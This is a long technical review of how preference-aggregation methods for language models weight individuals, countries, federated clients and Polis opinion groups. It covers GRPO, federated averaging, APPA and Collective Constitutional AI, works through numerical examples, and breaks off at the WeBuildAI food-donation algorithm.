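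Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train a separate policy for each reward function rather than proposing a max-min objective. They suggest showing users several policies' answers, combining those answers into one, letting the user choose a policy, or picking a policy at random in proportion to its weight. They also prove that removing reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population need not harm calibration much. Doing so could exclude dangerous views, but it could also give zero weight to a small group whose preferences are unusual but reasonable.

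### A jury of personal reward models

Freedman makes each person a unit. The system first learns a few shared reward components from many annotators, then describes each person by how much weight they put on each component. Each personal reward model in a jury ranks the language model's candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. This method is not a power mean, because rankings contain no information about how well off anyone is. It therefore doesn't need a common reward scale, but it also can't give priority to people with low rewards.

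Every juror has an equal vote, so the population weights depend on who sits on the jury. Drawing jurors at random from the population weights groups by their size on average, and giving each group the same number of seats weights them equally. Freedman demonstrated the effect with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values differed on six moral dimensions such as care, equality and respect for authority. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted reward models ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the person's true rewards. The experiment supplied the six dimensions in advance, so it didn't test how well the system can learn them.

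On a question about gender equality, juries of 30 from each of the three centuries usually chose different answers from one another, whichever of four voting rules they used. A mixed jury with equal numbers from each century usually chose the 16th-century jury's answer under two of the rules and the 20th-century jury's answer under the other two. Across three questions, the usual winner depended on the voting rule in two of nine cases with single-century juries and two of three with mixed juries, so the choice of rule matters more when the jurors disagree more.

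The jury can also change as people's values do. The system keeps the shared components fixed, recruits the same number of new annotators in each period, and keeps only those recruited in the last ω periods, so each period has a weight of 1/ω. A longer window makes the sample larger and more reliable but gives more weight to old opinions. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, old opinions can increase the distance between the jury's values and the current population's by up to (ω − 1)δ/2.

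## Countries and federated clients as the units

Unlike inferred clusters, countries have names and populations known from a census. A developer who trains a model on surveys from several countries can therefore weight the countries by how much data each has, by population, or equally. Each choice can lead to a different model.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the early attempts to train a language model for whichever of several countries it serves worst. The method is abbreviated GRPO, as is Group Relative Policy Optimization, a different and better-known training algorithm.

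The method builds on direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers. The loss for each pair is −log σ(βh), where β is a positive constant and h measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when h is 0 and falls as h rises. A group's loss is the average over its pairs. The method aims to minimise the highest group loss, which is the max-min objective with losses in place of rewards.

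The algorithm treats training as a game between two players. One adjusts the language model to lower a weighted average of the groups' losses, while the other adjusts the group weights α_g, which add up to 1, to raise that average. The second player does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the first does best by lowering that loss.

In practice the weights change gradually. At each step, the algorithm draws a group with probability equal to its share of the data, N_g/N, and then draws one of that group's pairs. It multiplies the group's weight, α_g, by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model in proportion to α_g × N/N_g.

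The factor N/N_g cancels the effect of data size. In the main test, Japan had 712 data points and China had 309, so the algorithm drew Japan 2.3 times as often as China. But if both had the same α_g, each Chinese example counted 2.3 times as much as each Japanese one.

A simpler method corrects only for data size. In simulations with two groups, the adaptive weights did slightly better than this method when the groups differed only in size, and much better when their preferences also differed, which can make one group harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues expect their method to improve little on ordinary training when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

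### A test with five countries

The main test used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan in GlobalOpinionQA. For each question, the country's most common answer was the preferred one, and a randomly chosen alternative was the rejected one. This reduces each country's answers to a plurality vote, so on a yes-or-no question, a country that splits 51 to 49 produces the same training pair as one that splits 95 to 5.

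Over five runs, group-robust training gave the worst-served country a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training did, and it narrowed the gap between countries. It gave more weight to the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order that Ramesh and colleagues list the countries. In that case, the country with the most data was among the worst served. The model was already worse at recognising these two groups' preferred answers before preference training, so the problem probably lay in the original model.

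The prompts included the group, so the model could learn to answer differently for each country. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, if such a model is fully flexible, the best policy for the worst-served group is also the best for the average, because each group gets its own best answers. The group weights then make no difference. They matter when the model is too limited to fit every group, and much more when everyone has to receive the same answer.

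Because the worst-case objective can lower average performance, Ramesh and colleagues also propose a compromise. Each group has a fixed weight μ_g, and its combined weight is (1 − χ)μ_g + χα_g, where χ (chi) is between 0 and 1. At χ = 0.5, every country keeps at least half of its fixed weight, and half of all the weight goes to whichever country is worst served. The developer has to choose the fixed weights.

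### Three sets of weights for the same countries

The next table shows what three choices would mean for these five countries. The populations are United Nations projections for 2025.

| Country | Data points | Population (millions) | Weight by data | Equal weight | Weight by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 238 | 22.5% | 20% | 7.1% |
| Egypt | 570 | 118 | 22.4% | 20% | 3.5% |
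| India | 376 | 1,464 | 14.8% | 20% | 43.6% |
| China | 309 | 1,416 | 12.2% | 20% | 42.2% |
| Japan | 712 | 123 | 28.0% | 20% | 3.7% |

Japan has the largest weight by data and nearly the smallest by population. India and China together have 27% of the weight by data and 86% by population. With equal weights for each country, one person in Japan counts about 12 times as much as one in India. Weighting by data raises this to more than 22 times.

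A country's data points reflect which questions pollsters asked there, not its population or even its number of respondents. If pollsters asked people in China another 300 questions, China's weight by data would nearly double, although nobody's opinion would have changed. There are moral arguments for counting people equally and for counting countries equally, but a longer questionnaire is a poor reason to give a country more influence.

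Suppose a developer chooses among three models by the plain average of their rewards, which has no inequality aversion. Each model has one reward in India and China and a different one in the other three countries.

| Model | India and China | Nigeria, Egypt and Japan | Score by data | Score with equal weights | Score by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
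| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

A wins by data, B wins with equal weights and C wins by population. The max-min objective also chooses B.

### Client weights in federated averaging

Federated learning involves the same choice. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* so that phones could help train a shared model, for example for text entry, without uploading their users' data. Banks, drug companies and hospitals have since tried it.

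Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, describe the standard algorithm, federated averaging. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains the model for a few steps on its own data and returns the change Δ_i. The server then adds a weighted average of the changes to the model:

new model = old model + (sum of p_i Δ_i) / (sum of p_i)

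Both sums run over the clients in that round, and p_i is the weight of client i. This weight is usually the client's share of all the samples, which makes the objective the same as if the developer had pooled all the data and counted every sample equally. Setting every p_i to the same value counts every client equally instead.

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, question whether the available samples should determine whom the model serves. In one of their examples, technical users own 70% of expensive phones but 5% of other phones. If expensive phones are 20% of all phones but 90% of those used in training, technical users are 18% of all users but 63.5% of the users in the training data.

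Their alternative assumes that the right weights are unknown and minimises the loss for the worst allowed mixture of clients. If every mixture is allowed, the worst one puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss, so the rule is again max-min.

Mohri and colleagues prove that the two approaches can differ even with unlimited data. Suppose two clients have equally many samples, and the model cannot tell from the inputs which client a sample comes from. The correct label is always 1 at the first client and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the second. To minimise the average loss, the model should predict 1 with a probability of 3/4, which gives the clients losses of 0.29 and 0.84. To minimise the worst client's loss, it should use a probability of 1/2, which gives both a loss of 0.69. Protecting the worst-served client therefore lowers its loss by about 0.14 but raises the other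 client's by about 0.4.

A developer can also restrict the mixtures to a few plausible ones, such as the three sets of country weights. This protects against choosing the wrong weights, but not necessarily against serving one country badly. Suppose a fourth model, D, has a reward of 0.55 in Egypt and 0.95 in the other four countries. Its lowest score under the three weightings is 0.86, so it beats B. If the developer allows every mixture, D's lowest score is 0.55 and B wins.

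*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) compares these rules by how they combine clients' results. Federated averaging uses the plain average, agnostic federated learning uses the minimum, and the paper's own method, PropFair, uses the geometric mean. Because the geometric mean needs positive rewards, PropFair defines a client's reward as M minus its loss, where M is a constant the developer picks. A client's influence on training is then proportional to p_i/(M − loss), where p_i is the client's weight, usually its share of the samples. If two clients have equal weights and losses of 1 and 2, the second has twice the influence of the first when M is 3, but only 1.125 times as much when M is 10. A large M therefore removes most of the inequality aversion, like the constants that developers add to learned rewards. Changing the exponent doesn't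 change p_i, so the weights usually remain tied to the data.

The minimum is also hard to estimate when clients have few samples. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the theoretical guarantee depends on the client with the fewest samples, and a phone typically has only a few hundred. A few unusual samples can make a client look like the worst served. When there are very many clients, Mohri and colleagues recommend using clusters of clients as the units. This makes the estimates more reliable but hides more inequality inside each unit.

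### How sampling changes the weights

The weights used in training can differ from the weights in the formula. Suppose three hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 patient records, so their weights are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. If the server picks two of the three at random in each round, it divides each one's weight by the total for the pair. When it picks the two smaller hospitals, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. Averaged over the three possible pairs, the weights are 0.59, 0.30 and 0.10. If the server picks only one hospital per round, each has an average weight of 1/3, however many records it has.

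*A General Theory for Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (2021) calls a sampling scheme unbiased if its expected update equals the update when every client takes part. The original version of federated averaging, which samples clients uniformly, does not always meet this condition. In the hospital example, a server could meet it by drawing one hospital at a time with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 and weighting each draw equally.

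The server has little control over which phones take part. According to Wang and colleagues' field guide, usually less than 1% of phones are available at any time, and a phone may join only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) notes that a client that misses a round has a weight of zero in it. If the same kinds of client keep missing rounds, their users have less influence on the finished model.

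*Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) separates two stages of selection. A phone must first enrol, which may require recent software or the user's consent, and then be available in a given round. Its probability of contributing is the product of the two stages' probabilities. Suppose half of a population has new phones, which enrol with probability 0.8 and join a given round with probability 0.1. The other half has old phones, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05. The products are 0.08 and 0.02, so new phones have 80% of the weight, although the formula weights all phones equally.

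To correct this, the server can divide each phone's update by its probability of contributing. An update from an old phone then counts four times as much as one from a new phone, so each half of the population has half of the weight. Correcting only for availability would leave the new phones with 67% of the weight, because they also enrol twice as often. Much of the earlier research dealt only with availability.

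Longer training does not remove the error. Morishita derives an error bound with a term that does not depend on the number of rounds. This term grows with the square of the error in the weights and the square of how much the clients differ. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (2024) also finds a lasting bias when some clients join more often than others. If clients have to wait several rounds before joining again, their shares depend less on availability, and the longest possible wait makes the shares equal.

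The correction requires information about phones that never enrolled, which the server often lacks. Morishita suggests matching the enrolled phones to known totals, such as the share of each region or type of device. This has the same weakness as reweighting annotators to match a census. If some phones cannot enrol at all, no weight can make up for their absence, because their probability of enrolling is zero. In Morishita's experiments on simulated data, for which the correct model was known, the full correction recovered the intended objective and matching totals recovered part of it.

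### The people behind one client

Of the usual clients, a phone comes closest to a single person, but the match is imperfect. If every phone gets equal weight, someone with two phones counts twice, a family that shares one phone counts once, and people without a suitable phone don't count. Weighting phones by their number of samples makes someone who types all day count more than someone who sends one message a week.

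If the clients are hospitals and each patient has one record, equal weights give a patient at a hospital with 500 records 16 times the influence of a patient at one with 8,000. Weighting by number of records gives each record the same influence, so a patient with ten visits may count ten times as much as a patient with one. To count patients equally, the server needs the number of patients at each hospital instead of the number of records it normally uses. It also has to rely on the counts hospitals report, and a hospital can increase its weight by inflating its count.

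Federated learning makes the choice of unit hard to revise because the data stay with the clients. If each hospital sends the server only its average reward, the server cannot regroup patients and recompute the scores, as a developer with a central dataset could. It therefore cannot find out whether older patients fare worse, or whether some patients have very bad results at a hospital with a good average.

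The hospitals could send power means instead of plain averages, along with their numbers of patients. The result is then the same as if every patient were a unit, as with the earlier population of 100, and the server never receives any individual patient's reward. But the hospitals have to agree on the exponent p beforehand.

### Federated preference training

Federated preference training applies the same approach to people's opinions of a language model's answers. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treated each country in GlobalOpinionQA as one client. The server's model answers a survey question by estimating how popular each option is or by ranking the options. Each client compares the answer with its country's preferences and returns a reward. The server combines the rewards and trains the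 model on the result.

The model's instructions refer to a "typical group" and do not name a country, so the same answer has to serve every country. Improving the answer for one country can make it worse for another, which could not happen in the test with five countries.

Each country answered only some of the survey questions, so a separate model, trained beforehand, predicts the country's answers to all of them. Every country can then judge every answer, and the number of questions a country was asked no longer determines its weight. That number can still affect the quality of the predictions, which are the standard for both training and testing.

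The 2025 evaluation trained one model, Gemma-2-2B, with four rules for combining rewards: the average, the minimum, the maximum, and an adaptive rule that favours countries with low past rewards. The model's rankings of options were scored from 0 to 1, with the most credit for putting a country's favourite first. With this score as the reward, the adaptive rule had the highest average over countries, at 0.61, against 0.58 for the average rule and 0.53 for the minimum rule. But the worst-served country did best under the average rule, at 0.47, followed by 0.45 under both the adaptive and maximum rules and 0.44 under the minimum rule.

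One possible reason is that the minimum rule took the lowest reward on each question instead of first averaging each country's rewards across questions. It can therefore reject a policy that serves every country well on average but serves a different country badly on each question. The countries' answers may also have been too similar for the choice of rule to matter much. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that their data may make agreement relatively easy.

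### APPA

*APPA*, the 2026 successor, tests the adaptive rule on three small models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The clients are countries in one set of experiments and US demographic groups in the other. For N groups with rewards r_1 to r_N, the rule is

log( (e^(α_1 r_1) + … + e^(α_N r_N)) / N )

Each group has its own positive α, and the α values add up to 1. A group's α is proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1), where h is a running average of its past rewards. For example, a group with h = 0.6 has an α about 7.4 times that of a group with h = 0.8. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the server uses the plain average instead.

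This formula is not a power mean or any other kind of average. If eight groups have the same history and each has a reward of 0.8, every power mean is 0.8, but the formula gives 0.1. The difference in scale matters little, because training rescales the rewards in each batch. When there are many groups, each α is usually small, and the formula is close to a weighted sum of the rewards, (α_1 r_1 + … + α_N r_N)/N. The formula thus favors badly served groups through weights that change during training, and no fixed exponent p describes this.

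The next table gives the results for ranking options. Each cell lists the score of the worst-served group, then the average over groups.

| Groups | Model | Before training | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.434, 0.461 | 0.359, 0.469 | 0.420, 0.475 | 0.461, 0.511 |
| Countries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351, 0.363 | 0.417, 0.526 | 0.431, 0.451 | 0.487, 0.536 |
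| Countries | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277, 0.326 | 0.353, 0.416 | 0.409, 0.422 | 0.429, 0.442 |
| US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.255, 0.383 | 0.309, 0.518 | 0.312, 0.500 | 0.315, 0.503 |
| US groups | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231, 0.364 | 0.270, 0.475 | 0.294, 0.434 | 0.285, 0.499 |
| US groups | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218, 0.334 | 0.210, 0.424 | 0.237, 0.428 | 0.230, 0.450 |

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with the average rule. This figure matches the first row, where the score is 0.359 under the average rule and 0.461 under APPA. However, the worst-served country already scored 0.434 before training. A preliminary stage, which taught the model the most common answer over all countries, cut this to 0.329, and the average rule raised it only to 0.359. APPA's score is about 6% higher than the original model's.

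When the models estimated how popular each option was, APPA's advantage for the worst-served country was about 4% for Gemma and Llama and 15% for Qwen. With US groups, the minimum rule did slightly better than APPA for the worst-served group in two of the three ranking tests. It also had a higher average than APPA when Qwen estimated popularity (0.823 compared with 0.780).

APPA has a higher average than the average rule in five of the six rows. If training worked perfectly, no rule could achieve a higher average of the training rewards than the average rule. Some of APPA's advantage must therefore come from how training went or how well its results carried over to new questions, rather than from a better balance between groups.

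Every country is one client in *APPA*'s experiments, so India has no more weight than a country with a hundredth of its population. The average rule therefore favours countries whose answers resemble those of many other countries in the survey, although *APPA* describes averaging as favouring majority groups. Adding ten European countries with similar opinions would move the average towards those opinions, even if their combined population were smaller than Nigeria's. The US groups also overlap, so a White Protestant man from the South influences the objective through four clients.

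## One person or one group, one vote: Polis and Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 about a thousand Americans helped write the rules for a language model using Polis, an online tool for large public discussions. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups based on their votes during the discussion, rather than by a category such as country, and gives every group the same weight, whatever its size.

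### From votes to opinion groups

The organiser of a Polis discussion writes a few opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time, choose agree, disagree or pass, and can add statements for others to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software uses these votes to group participants. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

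Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, then places each participant on a two-dimensional map. K-means clustering assigns each person to the group with the nearest centre. The software tries two to five groups and picks the number with the best silhouette score. Because votes keep arriving, Polis switches to a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row.

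For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement as

(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

Passes count as votes, so they lower the estimate. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate 1/2 when nobody in the group has voted on the statement. Multiplying the estimates for all groups gives the statement's group-informed consensus. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, writes in *Group Informed Consensus* that the aim is to counter the "tyranny of the majority". One small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low.

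In 2015 activists in Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether Uber should operate there. After moderation, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it, but both groups strongly favoured compulsory liability insurance for drivers.

### The product as a power mean

With G groups, raising the product of the groups' agreement rates to the power 1/G gives their geometric mean and doesn't change the order of the statements. Ranking statements by group-informed consensus is therefore the same as ranking them by a power mean with p = 0 and equal weight for each group. Each group's input to the mean is the share who agree. Unlike learned rewards, these shares have a natural zero and a common scale, but they measure how many people agree with a statement, not how much it matters to them.

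Suppose one group has 900 people and the other has 100. Statement A has the support of 80% of the large group and 20% of the small one. Statement B has the support of 55% of each. Without the added 1 and 2, which make little difference here, A scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and B scores 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. B ranks higher, although 74% of all participants support A.

| Weights | p | Statement A | Statement B |
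|---|---|---|---|
| Size-proportional | 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Size-proportional | 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Group-equal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Group-equal | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

B wins here because of the weights, not the exponent. With equal weights for each group, B wins even without inequality aversion. With weights proportional to group size, B wins only if p is below about −1.6. One more supporter of A in the small group raises the product 36 times as much as one more in the large group. The weights account for a factor of 9, and the small group's lower agreement accounts for a factor of 4.

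Treating each person as a unit would give a minority no comparable protection. Each person's reward would be 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. For any p above 0, the power mean is s^(1/p), where s is the share who agree, so statements with a larger share always rank higher. For p at or below 0, the score is zero unless everyone agrees. With yes-or-no votes, the formula must therefore treat the minority as a group to protect it without requiring unanimity.

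### Dividing the larger group

Now divide the 900 people into smaller groups. The table gives the product for each division.

| Groups | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 0.160 | 0.303 |
| 450, 450 and 100, with the halves alike | 0.128 | 0.166 |
| 450, 450 and 100, with the halves at 85% and 25% on B | 0.128 | 0.117 |
| 300, 300, 300 and 100, with the thirds alike | 0.102 | 0.092 |

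Changing the groups can change the result even if nobody changes a vote. Dividing the large group into two identical halves gives its members more total weight, as splitting R+S did earlier, so B's lead shrinks. A takes the lead if the two halves instead disagree about B, or if the large group is divided into three identical groups.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five, which is how many groups *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports for a Taiwanese discussion of AI regulation. A fixed cut-off therefore becomes stricter as the number of groups rises, unless the organiser first takes the nth root of the score, where n is the number of groups.

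The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, warns that the score can vary significantly with the chosen groups, and its page *Opinion Group* states that there is no one "right way" to detect them. Even the number of groups is often in doubt. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis discussions. Polis had reported two groups in 85 of the 114 discussions with a recorded number. Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes and got the same number in only 70 of 112 cases, with more groups in 33 and fewer in 9.

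The difference arises because Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the groups depend on the order in which votes arrived. The exported data do not include these intermediate results, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data. The recomputed groups are not necessarily better. But in over a third of the discussions, the same votes supported two different numbers of groups, and the choice between them could change which statements ranked highest.

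The map can also hide a minority. In the Uber discussion, its two dimensions captured 28% of the variation in votes, so people whose votes differed in other ways could end up among people they disagreed with. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that k-means may put people in a group whose centre is far from their position. It suggests clustering methods that aim to represent participants' attitudes fairly.

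### A public constitution for a language model

Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write a constitution, a list of principles, for a language model. In Constitutional AI, a model revises its answers to follow its constitution, then learns from an AI system's judgements of which answers follow the principles better. These judgements replace human judgements of harmlessness.

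Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The organisers supplied 21 opening statements, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive material. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

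Polis found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. These sizes add up to 1,094, more than the reported number of participants. If the sizes are roughly right, each person in the smaller group had about 1.8 times the weight of a person in the larger one.

Huang and colleagues took the statements with the highest group-informed consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This made the two constitutions easier to compare, but the public's votes did not determine the number. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if the groups agree equally. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one would have been excluded despite 89% support overall, while one with 86% support in each group would have been included.

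The researchers then merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. The final constitution had 75 principles. About half of its concepts overlapped with Anthropic's, but it put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

The rule excluded the questions that divided the groups most. For example, it rejected both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution therefore didn't settle which should come first, and Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between principles to the model.

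Scoring statements separately can also miss good compromises. Suppose a constitution has room for two principles. All of one group and 40% of the other support statement C, and the proportions are reversed for statement D. Statements E and F each have 64% support in both groups. E and F are chosen because they each score 0.41, while C and D each score 0.40. But a constitution made up of C and D would have average support of 70% in each group, compared with 64% for E and F. Here too, the result depends on whether one averages before or after applying the power mean.

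Group-equal weights may have made little difference in this experiment because participants mostly agreed. The median statement had a polarisation index of 0.25, where 0 means that everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split. If nobody passes, an index of 0.25 corresponds to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5%. The paper does not report how many principles a plain headcount would have changed, but the researchers published the votes, so others could calculate this.

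### What changed in the trained model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, a barely statistically significant difference. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability.

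The public model's answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans at every point on the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the model more often declined to give political opinions. It also refused to tell a very scary story, in line with a principle that favours the least scary answer.

This comparison shows the effect of replacing a whole constitution, so it can't show whether weighting groups equally helped either group. It also didn't directly measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow specific principles.

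### Later work on public constitutions

Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, according to its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024). For its 2026 constitution, the company sought feedback from external experts and earlier Claude models, Enterprise AI World reported in *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

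The Collective Intelligence Project has since adapted the method for open-source models. Its *Community Models* framework lets any group write a constitution together and use it to shape a model. The project's *Community Model Library* includes one model for people returning from long prison terms and another for an organisation concerned with religion and AI. With separate models, no one has to weigh these communities against one another, but each community still has to decide how to weigh its own members.

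In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep disagreements that Polis's rule would filter out. If a dispute about values persists after informed discussion and divides identifiable groups, the constitution would include the minority's wording beside the main one, with equal standing. A later revision could adopt the minority's wording. The developer would decide how the model handles the dispute, for example by presenting both positions or by asking a human.

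### Counting persons equally

The usual argument for one person, one vote is that everyone's interests matter equally. In the earlier example, choosing B over A loses 225 supporters in the large group and gains 35 in the small one. Group-equal weights let each supporter gained outweigh more than six lost, and people in the large group may reasonably ask why their interests count for less.

Huang and colleagues defend their process partly by citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that a fair procedure gives no party an arbitrary advantage. They point out that every participant was equally able to express views and vote. But this does not guarantee that every participant had an equal effect on the result, because their selection rule gave the 386 people in the smaller group as much weight as the 708 in the larger one.

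Social choice theorists call a method anonymous if its result stays the same when two people exchange their votes. Anonymity does not settle the dispute, because Polis satisfies it. If two participants exchanged all their votes, they would also exchange places on the map, and Polis's scores would not change. Polis does not follow the stronger principle that a vote should count the same however many people think alike. Like the uniform weights that Rosenfeld and Xu discuss, that principle is not neutral.

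A more practical argument for a headcount is that people are easier to identify than opinion groups, and its result does not depend on how they are grouped. Under Polis, a person's weight depends on where the software draws group boundaries and falls as more people join the same group, so participants cannot know their weight when they vote.

However, a headcount depends on who takes part. In the Uber discussion, the organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook. If they had reached twice as many taxi drivers, the headcount would have moved towards the taxi drivers' views, but the group-equal score would have changed much less if the groups and their agreement rates had stayed the same. This is a good reason to prefer group-equal weights when participants select themselves, but a weak one when the organisers recruit a sample to match the population, as in the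 American experiment.

### Counting groups equally

Small and colleagues defend group-informed consensus as a way to respect minority dissent. If the same 100 people lose every vote to the same 900, their equal votes never get them anything they want. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a related concern that the public constitution is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates reduces this problem, because a majority cannot pass a statement that a recognised group unanimously opposes.

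But Polis finds its groups in the votes of a single discussion, so they are not necessarily lasting minorities. Voting lasted a median of 11 days in the discussions that Gelauff studied, and a group might share only a view about taxis. The rule also doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread across the groups. If 10% of each group strongly oppose a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement scores 0.81 and passes easily. In the American experiment, people with disabilities gained a principle because both groups supported it, not because they formed a group of their own.

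Huang and colleagues did not analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so they could not check whether particular minorities usually lost. Beltoft and colleagues propose keeping a record of which constituencies hold minority positions in successive versions of a constitution. This record would identify a lasting minority more directly than clustering one set of votes, without giving its members extra votes.

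Giving a group more weight also protects others only if the group uses that weight well. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a committee of 50 that voted on principles by majority. Developers held some seats, and citizens chosen by lot from a population of 1,000 filled the rest. When at least three quarters of citizens tried to sabotage the constitution, nearly all the accepted principles were harmful if developers had a quarter of the seats or none. With three quarters of the seats, developers kept nearly all harmful principles out. But the simulation assumed that every developer was honest. A dishonest group with the same seats could have blocked good principles and passed bad ones.

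Another argument for weighting groups equally treats votes as evidence. People who think alike may share the same mistakes, so hearing from more of them adds little. Suppose everyone estimates the same fact equally well, the errors of any two members of a group have a correlation of ρ, and different groups' errors are independent. A group of n people then provides as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With ρ = 0, the groups of 900 and 100 count as 900 and 100. With ρ = 0.01, they count as about 90 and 50. With ρ = 0.1, they count as about 9.9 and 9.2, so the best estimate would give them almost equal weight. Huang and colleagues applied similar logic to statements, though not to people, when they merged duplicates.

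This argument applies to a question such as whether a rule would reduce misinformation, but not to what people need or want, because 900 people with the same need still have 900 needs. Agreement is also poor evidence of shared error. Polis groups people who vote alike, so it would give less weight per person to a large group whose members had independently reached the right answer. The American participants voted on which rules an AI should follow, a question that mixes predictions about what would work with preferences.

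Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm than by one from Polis. Weights can also fall between one vote per person and one vote per group, as they do for countries in the European Parliament. Small and colleagues plan to let Polis participants mark statements as important to them, as well as agreeing or disagreeing. An objective with persons as units and a low p could then give priority to people with a lot at stake, whether or not the software had put them in a group.

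## Weights chosen by the stakeholders: an algorithm for food donations

Participants in the American Polis discussion had no say in how much each opinion group counted, but in Pittsburgh the people who give, transport, receive and assign surplus food proposed the weights themselves. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with them for a year on an algorithm that recommends which organisation should get a donation.

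The service, a nonprofit called 412 Food Rescue, takes calls from shops and caterers that have food about to expire. A staff member called a dispatcher picks a recipient, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. A dispatcher could face more than 100 donations on a busy day. About 70% of the donations were going to 20% of the recipient organisations, and the nonprofit wanted to spread the food more fairly, but this could mean longer drives.

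### From personal models to a ranking

The participants were 3 staff, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers (one a couple who took part together) and 6 donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in up to eight features, such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. An algorithm then estimated how much weight each participant put on each feature.

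Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and chose between it and the learned model. Ten preferred the learned model. One man kept his own rule because he trusted principles more than his case-by-case judgements, although the rule matched only 76% of his answers to new questions and the learned model matched 90%.

A participant's model scores how much good a donation would do for society, not how much the participant would gain, so the scores are opinions rather than rewards.

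For every donation, each model ranks all the available organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. If there are m organisations, a model gives m − k points to the one in position k. With a weight w_i for participant i, who puts organisation x in position k_i(x), the organisation's score is

B(x) = w_1 (m − k_1(x)) + … + w_n (m − k_n(x))

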